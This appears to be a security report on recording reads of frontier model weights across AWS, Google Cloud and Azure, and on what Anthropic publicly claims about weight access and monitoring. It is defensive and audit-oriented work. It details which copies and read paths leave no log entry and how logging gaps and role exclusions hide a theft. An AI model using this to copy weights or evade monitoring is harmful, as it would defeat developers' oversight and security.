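A team that wants fewer records may look for the account that produces most of them. Suppose that researchers and training jobs add ten full loads a day to the 1,000 loads by serving machines. The serving role then produces 99 percent of the records, and they all look alike. Excluding that role cuts CloudTrail's charge from about $126 a day to $1.25 and leaves only the records of people and jobs that somebody might want to look into.

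A sensible engineer might well do this, because AWS presents event selectors as a way to control costs. An exemption on Google Cloud would have the same effect.

If someone used the serving role's credentials to make one unauthorized copy of the weights, full logging would produce 125,000 records of it, about 0.1 percent of the day's total. That is too few to stand out by volume, but an investigator could still trace them to a load with no matching machine start.

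With the role excluded, CloudTrail keeps none of the 125,000 records. The day's log contains ten loads by researchers and training jobs, each with a known purpose, so nothing in it looks suspicious. The team has also lost the records of the 1,000 legitimate loads, so it can't look for an extra one.

The serving role is probably the worst one to leave out of the read logs. It can read the whole model, and more machines use its credentials than any other role's, so an intruder has more places to obtain them. The filter saves about $125 a day but leaves no record of what those credentials read.

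The saving may be smaller on Azure, where the developer would have to use a transformation to drop the serving role's records. Microsoft plans to charge for processing discarded data beyond the first half of the incoming data. Dropping the serving role's records would discard 99 percent of the data, so the developer would pay for processing 49 percent. Microsoft's price list doesn't yet give a date for this charge.

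A better compromise is to separate the archive from the search tool. The developer can send every read record to cheap storage and forward only the other roles' records and the one-line summaries of the serving loads to the tool analysts use each day. On AWS, this still costs $125 a day in event charges. On Azure, the archive adds about $47 a day plus storage, while the Log Analytics bill falls to almost nothing, apart from any charge for filtering. Analysts would have about 1.25 million detailed records a day to search instead of 126 million. If a summary line had no matching machine start, they could pull the 125,000 records behind it from the archive.

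## Showing when read logging was on and which copies it covered

A developer that pays for read logging still has to show when it turned logging on and which copies of the weights it covers. The read log isn't enough on its own, because a month without records could mean that nobody read the weights or that logging was off. The default log can help because it records configuration changes, which include turning read logging on or off.

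### The record of a change to read logging

On AWS, the most useful entry is for PutEventSelectors, the call that sets what a trail records. AWS's *Logging management events* treats setting up logging as a management event, so the default log should include this call. CloudTrail records each request's parameters, so the entry should also contain the new selector, which shows which buckets the trail covered from then on. To find out what it covered before, a reviewer needs the previous PutEventSelectors entry.

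Five other calls create, change, delete, start or stop a trail: CreateTrail, UpdateTrail, DeleteTrail, StartLogging and StopLogging. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security checklists, recommends an alarm on these five. The filter for that alarm in Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v4.0.1 L1.audit* leaves out PutEventSelectors. A developer who copied the filter would be alerted if somebody stopped the trail, but not if somebody removed the weights bucket from it, so it's worth adding PutEventSelectors to the filter.

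If someone stops a trail, CloudTrail's Event history still has a record of it. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, changes to a trail don't affect the Event history, which continues to record management events. The Event history covers one account and one Region at a time, so the reviewer has to check the right ones. AWS accepts PutEventSelectors only from the Region where the customer created the trail, so the entry for that call should be in that Region's history. Filtering by the event source `cloudtrail.amazonaws.com` finds all six calls in one search. If the developer relies on server access logs instead, the entry to look for is PutBucketLogging.

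On Google Cloud, the setting for read logging is part of the IAM policy, so a change to it appears in the Admin Activity log as SetIamPolicy. Every change to who may use the project has the same name, and a busy project may have many of them. To tell them apart, a reviewer can look at the difference between the old and new policies, which the entry includes, as Google Cloud's *Class AuditData (1.8.0)* explains. For a change to logging, Google Cloud documents four fields:

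| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | REMOVE | Whether the change added or removed the setting |
| Service | `storage.googleapis.com` | The service whose logging changed |
| Log type | DATA_READ | The type of log |
| Exempted member | `model-loader` | An account whose exemption changed, if any |

A reviewer can date changes to exemptions as well as to the main setting, though changes to an exclusion filter appear in separate log entries. The organization, folder and project each hold the audit logs for their own policies, so the reviewer needs the logs from all three.

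These details may be lost when logs are exported. Permiso Security's *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test in which the company turned off audit logging for every service in a Google Cloud organization. Google's log viewer showed the change in full. In the copy sent to an outside analysis system, the part of the entry that described the change was empty, so the entry no longer showed whether logging had been turned on or off. Another policy change, to a role, kept its details, and Permiso found no documented rule for which entries lose theirs. This is one company's test, and other export routes may behave differently. A developer can check its own route by making a harmless change to a test project's logging and comparing the two copies.

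On Azure, creating or editing a diagnostic setting is a control-plane operation, so the activity log should record it as `Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/write`. The operation for removing a setting is `Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/delete`. Microsoft's guide to diagnostic settings doesn't describe these entries, so here too it is sensible to make a test change and check that it appears in the log.

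Two features of Azure can mislead a reviewer who is working out when read logging was on. A storage account's blob service can have up to five diagnostic settings, so deleting one doesn't necessarily stop the collection of read records. Microsoft also warns that if somebody deletes a storage account and later recreates it, the old setting may apply to the new account. Read records could then start arriving even though nobody had recently turned logging on.

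### How far back the records go

The default log, Event history, records only changes to settings, so if a developer turned on data events three years ago and hasn't changed the setting since, it contains nothing about them. The reviewer has to start from the current selector and work backward. If that selector covers the weights and Event history shows no change to the trail, then for the last 90 days the trail was set to log reads of them.

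How much further a reviewer can go depends on how long each provider keeps the two kinds of log:

| | Configuration log | Read records, once turned on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90 days in the Event history | In the customer's bucket until the customer deletes them |
| Google Cloud | 400 days | 30 days |
| Azure | 90 days | 30 days in Log Analytics, or until the customer deletes them from a storage account |

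Suppose a developer says on January 15, 2026 that it has logged every read of its weights for the past two years. If it has kept only AWS's default configuration log, its evidence about its logging settings begins in October 2025 and covers about an eighth of those two years. Azure's activity log goes back equally far.

On Google Cloud, the developer could trace its settings back to December 2024, which covers a little over half of the two years. But it would have the read records only from mid-December 2025 onward.

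A two-year claim therefore needs copies of both logs, and the copying has to start before the originals expire. According to AWS, customers can view events older than 90 days only if they created a trail before the activity happened. If the developer in this example had exported nothing, it could make the claim in late 2027 at the earliest, and only if it saved its remaining logs immediately.

Configuration records are easy to keep because there are few of them. On AWS, a trail delivers them to a bucket, where customers can keep them indefinitely, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. On Google Cloud, a sink can route copies of the Admin Activity log to Cloud Storage. On Azure, a diagnostic setting can send the activity log to a storage account.

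The details that Permiso found missing on Google Cloud matter most for old entries, because the exported copy is the only one left after 400 days. If that copy lacks the details, it shows that the policy changed but not how. A simple precaution on any cloud is to save the settings themselves every month and after each change. On AWS, the command `get-event-selectors` prints a trail's current selectors, and on Google Cloud `get-iam-policy` prints the policy. The dated files show a reviewer what the settings were at each save, though they miss any change that somebody reversed between two saves.

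The serving machines' reads provide another rough check on whether logging was on. In the cost example, these machines loaded the model 1,000 times a day, so a day with no read records would almost certainly mean that logging had failed. A normal day's records are weaker evidence that logging was complete, because it could have worked for the serving role and still missed other callers.

### A year with three gaps

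Suppose a developer keeps its weights on AWS in a bucket called `example-weights`. It has had a trail for years that records management events in every Region. In 2025, the following happens, with each change to the trail at 09:00 UTC:

| Date | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | An administrator adds data events for every object in `example-weights` | PutEventSelectors |
| June 2 | A research team creates a bucket called `example-tuned` and saves an adapted copy of the model in it | CreateBucket |
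| September 15 | Somebody stops the trail during maintenance | StopLogging |
| September 17 | Somebody restarts it | StartLogging |

Nobody adds the second bucket to the selector, so the trail does not record reads of the adapted model. The diagram shows the result, where each character represents about ten days.

```text
                 Jan  Feb  Mar  Apr  May  Jun  Jul  Aug  Sep  Oct  Nov  Dec
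example-weights  ---  ---  -##  ###  ###  ###  ###  ###  #!#  ###  ###  ###
example-tuned                             ---  ---  ---  ---  ---  ---  ---

#  read logging on     -  read logging off
!  on, apart from the two-day stop     blank  no bucket yet
```

A reviewer who opens the Event history on January 15, 2026, finds none of the four changes, because the last one is 120 days old. The reviewer has to get the evidence from the log files that the trail delivered during the year.

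Those files can show when the September stop began and ended. If integrity validation is on, CloudTrail produces an hourly digest file, a signed list of the log files delivered in that hour and their hashes. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* says that CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so inactivity doesn't explain a missing digest. When somebody stops the trail, CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including StopLogging. When somebody restarts it, the first new digest has empty fields where the previous digest's details would normally be.

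A missing digest doesn't prove that somebody stopped the trail. A faulty access policy on the log bucket can also prevent delivery, although CloudTrail tries to deliver those digests once the policy is fixed. The reviewer should therefore look for a StopLogging event in the last log files before the gap and confirm that validation was on all year. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says validation is on by default for new trails created in the console, but customers who use the command line have to turn it on.

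During the two-day stop, the trail recorded neither data events nor management events, so it would have no entry for a third bucket created on September 16. The Event history still recorded configuration changes, but its entries for those days expired in mid-December.

If the developer had noticed the gap in October, it could have downloaded those entries in time, and they might have provided some evidence about reads. If `example-weights` used a key from AWS's Key Management Service, the Event history would have included the decryption requests, which customers can't exclude. One such request may cover many reads, so the developer would have learned which roles were active but probably not which files they read.

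By January, the strongest statement the developer can support is something like this:

> From March 10 to December 31, 2025, we had CloudTrail set to log every read of the objects in `example-weights`, except for 48 hours from 09:00 UTC on September 15. We kept the log files from that period, and they pass AWS's integrity check. We have no CloudTrail read records for this bucket before March 10, or for `example-tuned` at any time.

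The statement uses the phrase "set to log" because AWS doesn't promise to deliver every data event. It assumes that the reviewer found no other change to the trail between March and December and no unexplained gap in the delivered files.

The percentage of days with read logging on is not much use for judging whether someone took the weights. A thief could download the whole model in well under a day, and the reads could have fallen entirely in one of the gaps. The percentage also depends on which buckets are counted. Read logging was on for `example-weights` for about 295 days, or 81 percent of the year. The second bucket existed for 213 days with no read logging at all, and counting a day for each bucket that existed gives 295 of 578 days, or about half.

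### Copies outside the bucket

The statement covers only reads that reach one bucket through Amazon S3. A model in use has many other copies, and the cloud provider records reads of only some of them. The table covers AWS, except for the row on Google's cache.

| Where the copy is | Log entry for a read | Related change in the default log |
|---|---|---|
| A replica bucket in another Region or account | A data event, if a trail covers that bucket | Setting up replication |
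| Google's Anywhere Cache | Probably a Data Access entry, if DATA_READ is on | Creating, pausing or disabling the cache |
| A caching server that the developer runs | None | Starting the server |
| A disk snapshot, read through the direct interface | A data event, if a trail covers snapshots | Creating or sharing the snapshot |
| A disk made from a snapshot | None | Creating and attaching the disk |
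| A shared file system | None for ordinary file reads | Creating the file system |
| A serving machine's own disk | None | Starting the machine |
| Accelerator memory | None | Starting the machine |

The last column helps a reviewer find copies. In the worked year, a reviewer would have learned from the CreateBucket entry for `example-tuned` that there was a second bucket to ask about. The default log doesn't show what anyone put in it, so the research team would have to provide that information.

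A replica bucket has its own address, so a selector that names only the original bucket doesn't cover it. Likewise, reads of a copy in another Google Cloud project or Azure storage account are logged only if read logging is turned on for that project or account.

Google's Anywhere Cache, a Cloud Storage feature, keeps copies of frequently read data close to the machines that use it. The Admin Activity log records when somebody creates, pauses, resumes or disables a cache. Google Cloud doesn't specify whether a read served from the cache produces the usual Data Access entry. It probably does, because the program still sends its request to Cloud Storage. A developer could check by reading the same file twice and counting the entries.

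The storage log does not record loads from a caching server that the developer runs itself. Suppose ten such servers each fetch a new model once and then supply it to the serving machines, which load it a thousand times a day. The storage log would contain only the ten fetches. The logging bill would fall by at least 99 percent, which could be mistaken for an improvement. To record the other loads, the developer would have to log requests on the caching servers.

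Disk snapshots are easy to overlook because engineers usually make them as backups. A snapshot is a copy of a virtual disk at one moment, so if the disk held weights, the snapshot does too. Programs can read snapshots directly, block by block, through AWS's EBS direct APIs. AWS lists these reads as data events with their own resource type, `AWS::EC2::Snapshot`, so a trail that covers every S3 bucket doesn't record them unless somebody adds that type.

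Each of these reads returns a block of 512 kibibytes, so reading a full 2 TB snapshot takes about 3.8 million requests. CloudTrail would charge just under $4 to log them. Each record names the snapshot and the block, not the file, so a reviewer would need to know what was on the disk to tell whether the blocks held weights.

The ordinary way to use a snapshot is to make a new disk from it and attach the disk to a machine. The default log records both steps as management events. The machine's reads from the attached disk are not calls to an AWS service, so CloudTrail does not log them.

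The same is true of most shared file systems, which let many machines open the same files as if they were on a local disk. CloudTrail does have a data event type for volumes in Amazon FSx, AWS's service for such file systems. AWS lists it under S3, which suggests it covers requests made through S3's interface. A training job that opens a checkpoint as a normal file doesn't use that interface. Some file systems can keep their own access log, but the developer has to turn it on, and it will be stored separately from the bucket's read records.

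Every serving machine loads the weights, or its slice of them, into accelerator memory, which is attached to the chips that run the model. Many also keep a copy on disk to restart quickly. The storage log records the transfer to the machine but nothing after that, so it does not show whether someone later copies the weights from the machine's disk.

The developer can collect other evidence on the machines that hold copies of the weights. An operating system can log which program opened a weight file, and sign-in records show who was on the machine at the time. Neither is part of the cloud provider's storage logs, and someone with full control of the machine may be able to alter both, so the developer should copy them to another system as they are written. A log of opened files doesn't cover reads from accelerator memory, because a program that has already loaded the model can read it without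 opening a file. For those reads, an investigator would have to rely on records of who could run programs on the machine and how much data left it over the network.

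## What frontier developers say about recording access to their weights

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's logging settings, so they must rely on what the developer publishes. A developer can claim to restrict access to its weights, to monitor access, to log access, or to log every read. Only the last claim requires all six conditions to hold. A developer could truthfully make any of the others while keeping no record of most reads.

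Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it restricts and monitors access to its weights and requires audit logging from its partners. In its 2025 security report, current safety policy and public list of safety goals, it doesn't claim to log every read of the weights. These three documents aren't exhaustive, because Anthropic also covers model weight security in its risk reports. The three documents also don't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI log or claim to log.

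### Approvals, bandwidth limits and monitoring

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is its name for a set of protections against misuse and theft. The security protections are meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but not the most capable states or insiders with privileged access.

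Under Anthropic's "two-party control", an employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. If Anthropic keeps records of these approvals, those records could show who requested access and why, which a storage log often doesn't, particularly when many researchers share one service account.

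But an approval, like a policy change in the default cloud log, shows who could have read the files, not whether they did.

Anthropic says the rule applies to employees. Serving machines presumably get access some other way, because a person can't approve each one every time it starts. In the earlier cost example, serving machines made 1,000 of the 1,010 daily loads, so approvals for people would cover at most about 1 percent of loads.

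Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. This works because weights are much larger than the text a model sends to users. Copying the hypothetical 2 TB model would take about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, giving a security team much longer to notice. These rates are illustrative. Anthropic doesn't publish its own, and in 2025 it called the controls preliminary.

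Unlike a storage log, a bandwidth limit also applies to copies on a machine's disk or in accelerator memory if someone tries to send them out over the network. It can't replace the log, because reads within the protected environment never cross the boundary where the limit applies.

Anthropic's closest statement to a claim about reads is that monitoring access to critical assets, including model weights, is "a key task". It says the approvals and bandwidth limits make this monitoring more manageable. It also lists centralized logging of security events, automated alerts for suspicious activity, and decoys that expose intruders. How much of this is read logging depends on what Anthropic counts as a security event. A failed login almost certainly qualifies, but a serving machine routinely loading the model may not.

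Anthropic's plans for improving these protections include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large companies have such exceptions. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of its own affect logging, for example by exempting a service account from audit logs.

### A plan for comprehensive records

Anthropic's stronger language about logs concerns a future in which AI can automate or dramatically speed up research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists logging as one of the measures for that time. The company says it will "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities", and it plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, including AI systems.

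Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a target date of January 1, 2027 for comprehensive records, under a heading about "moving toward" this state. Roadmap goals are public targets that the company intends to grade itself on, not hard commitments, so this goal is not evidence that such records already exist.

Even if Anthropic meets the target, the records may not include every read of the weights, because the roadmap doesn't define "critical AI development activities". Loading a checkpoint to continue a training run would surely count. Loading a finished model to answer customers might not, because that is arguably operation rather than development. But Anthropic gives preventing theft as one reason for the project, and that reason would make little sense if the project left out the machines that serve customers, which hold most of the copies.

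The roadmap's public version also has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections, so Anthropic may already log every read and have decided not to say so. The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to withhold details such as which buckets a trail covers or when logging was off. It is a weaker reason to withhold the statement that every read since a certain date has a record, because that would give an attacker little help. A developer with known gaps in its logging could still give the details privately to an auditor.

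Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists candidate security projects from February 2026. One was a pilot in which researchers and training systems would interact with models only through programming interfaces, not through the raw weights. Far fewer principals would have read the weight files, so an unusual read would have been easier to spot in the access records. Anthropic chose two other projects.

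One of those was a prototype of a highly secure research environment with isolated networks. The other checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that a prototype of this check was running on production systems. The check should help detect someone tampering with a model or replacing it. It wouldn't reveal a theft, because copying the weights leaves the original and its outputs unchanged.

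### Monitoring people and naming models

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, notes that offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. This seems to refer to monitoring how people use the models, so it isn't good evidence of a gap in read logs. It does show that a carefully designed monitoring system can still miss some of the people and machines it was built to cover.

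The post also describes two Claude products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. The filters aren't part of the weights, so anyone who copied the files behind Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. To log every read of Mythos 5's weights, Anthropic would therefore have to include reads by the machines that serve Fable 5 to the public.

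### How the statements compare with the six conditions

The table groups Anthropic's main statements by claim. The rule about approved systems comes from its ASL-2 standard, an earlier set of protections that ASL-3 builds on.

| What Anthropic says | Kind of claim | Condition it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Employees need a second person's approval to reach the weights | Access is restricted | Identifying the reader, for employees only |
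| Weight copies may sit only on approved, restricted systems | Access is restricted | Covering every copy |
| Limits apply to data leaving the environments that hold weights | Access is restricted, with some monitoring | None directly |
| The company monitors access to weights and centrally logs security events | Access is monitored | Having logging on, for whatever counts as an event |
| Partners must have audit logging | Some activity is logged | Covering every copy |
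| The company will keep comprehensive central records of critical development activities | A goal for January 2027 | Having logging on, covering every copy, excluding nobody, keeping the records |

The rule about approved systems is useful because a developer can't turn on read logging for a bucket it has forgotten, and a reviewer can start from the list of approved systems. But the rule isn't evidence that read logging is on for every system on the list.

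None of the statements addresses records that a cloud provider fails to deliver. Anthropic also doesn't say who has access to delete or change its central logs, and such access was the problem in the Ubiquiti case.

The ASL-3 standard doesn't settle these questions. Anthropic expected it to involve "weight access minimization and monitoring" and "log management", among other measures. A detailed record of every read could fit both phrases, but so could a weekly review of failed logins.

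### Weights in other companies' data centers

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, infers that Amazon and Google both hold copies of Claude in many data centers, based on the number of regions where they offer it. Anthropic is also building its own data centers and using more "bare-metal" machines, which run without a cloud provider's usual software layer. Because of this expansion, it added roadmap goals in October 2026 for platform security and the physical security of data centers.

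Each cloud has its own settings for read logging, so a developer would need to meet the six conditions separately on all three. It might also have to ask a provider for records of reads from any storage the provider owns. On bare metal, the developer may have to build its own read log. A developer that also uses Oracle Cloud or CoreWeave, a specialist provider of AI computing, would need to find out which object reads those companies record by default.

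Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logging and approval for access to model deployments. It doesn't specify which events a partner must log, how long the partner must keep the records, or whether Anthropic can see them. All three would affect whether Anthropic could vouch for reads on a partner's machines.

### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

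Habryka's post, on the online forum LessWrong, is an argument that those partners could steal the weights themselves. It concerns version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which was then in force. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers, and its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams.
2. Its weights run in ordinary data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
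3. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. Few data centers have the protections needed to keep weights safe from someone with that access.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably failing to meet its commitment.

Habryka doubts that Anthropic has cameras in these data centers or "verifiably untamperable access logs" of who entered the rooms and touched the machines. He argues that even if it did, it could hardly confirm that the logs were accurate. The logs he means would record physical access, not reads from storage.

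Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including cloud platforms, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka remained skeptical without more detail. He later reported a short follow-up in which Clinton pointed to a change Anthropic had made to the policy on May 14, 2025.

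That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed in the thread that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current AI capabilities.

Much of the dispute then concerned who counts as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has or can request access to systems that process model weights. Habryka thought "insider" meant Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that including everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines would expand the group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and he expected most of them to work at Anthropic. He wasn't sure why the policy was worded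 as it was.

Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger, because the definition of an insider appears in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees" and a separate part of the standard covers partners' environments. Habryka also pointed out a problem with Karnofsky's narrower definition. Under it, a data center worker with access to the machines but no authorization to use the weights would no longer be an excluded insider.

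It is less clear that Anthropic was failing to meet its commitment in practice. The post contains no evidence that anyone at a cloud company could extract the weights, and Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult. Habryka himself estimated a chance of about 6 percent that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such an attempt worth the risk within a year, and said he didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

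In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the lists of required controls for future models with arguments that a developer should be able to make about risk. The current version still commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, but it doesn't define an insider, so it remains unclear whether cloud staff count as insiders.

Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky addressed the doubt about access logs in the thread. A different form of it applies to storage logs. AWS's integrity check guards against tampering by an intruder or a dishonest administrator at the developer, but not by AWS itself, which could in principle leave out a record before signing the log files. Most customers can reasonably accept this risk, given the harm AWS would suffer if the omission were discovered. But a developer that counts its cloud providers among its possible attackers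 can't treat their logs as independent evidence.

### Who could check the records

Anthropic has several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, some of which required outside audits. The ASL-3 standard also calls for auditors to test a sample of its controls, which can reveal careless practice. If 5 percent of access approvals were faulty, a random sample of 60 would include at least one faulty approval about 95 percent of the time.

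An auditor can't find reads that are missing from the log by sampling it. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the log with a separate source, such as the list of serving machine starts. Outsiders can't tell from a certificate whether anyone did this.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers set up audit teams that report to the board and examine logging, access controls and weight protection as well as the models' behavior. They argue that auditing a model's behavior does not protect its weights from theft, and they find little evidence that current outside checks cover a developer's wider organizational controls. Audit teams would need access to sensitive material such as logs, which itself creates a security risk.

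According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. That could give a board reason to ask about read logs. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some future models, although it says it can't commit to this alone. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels in a 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, on securing model weights. If a company said it had reached a given level, readers would know which attackers it expected to withstand, but they would still need to ask about its read records.

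Outside evaluators could also check, but some of them may gain read access to the weights themselves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, defines the deepest level of evaluator access as including a model's full weights, and lists model theft and stolen credentials among the risks of outside access. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

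Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, but it hasn't said that this access will include the weights. If it does, the evaluators' reads should go into the same log as everyone else's, and someone other than the evaluators should check them. An evaluator asked to verify the logging itself would need only the settings, the read records and an independent list of copies, not the weights themselves.
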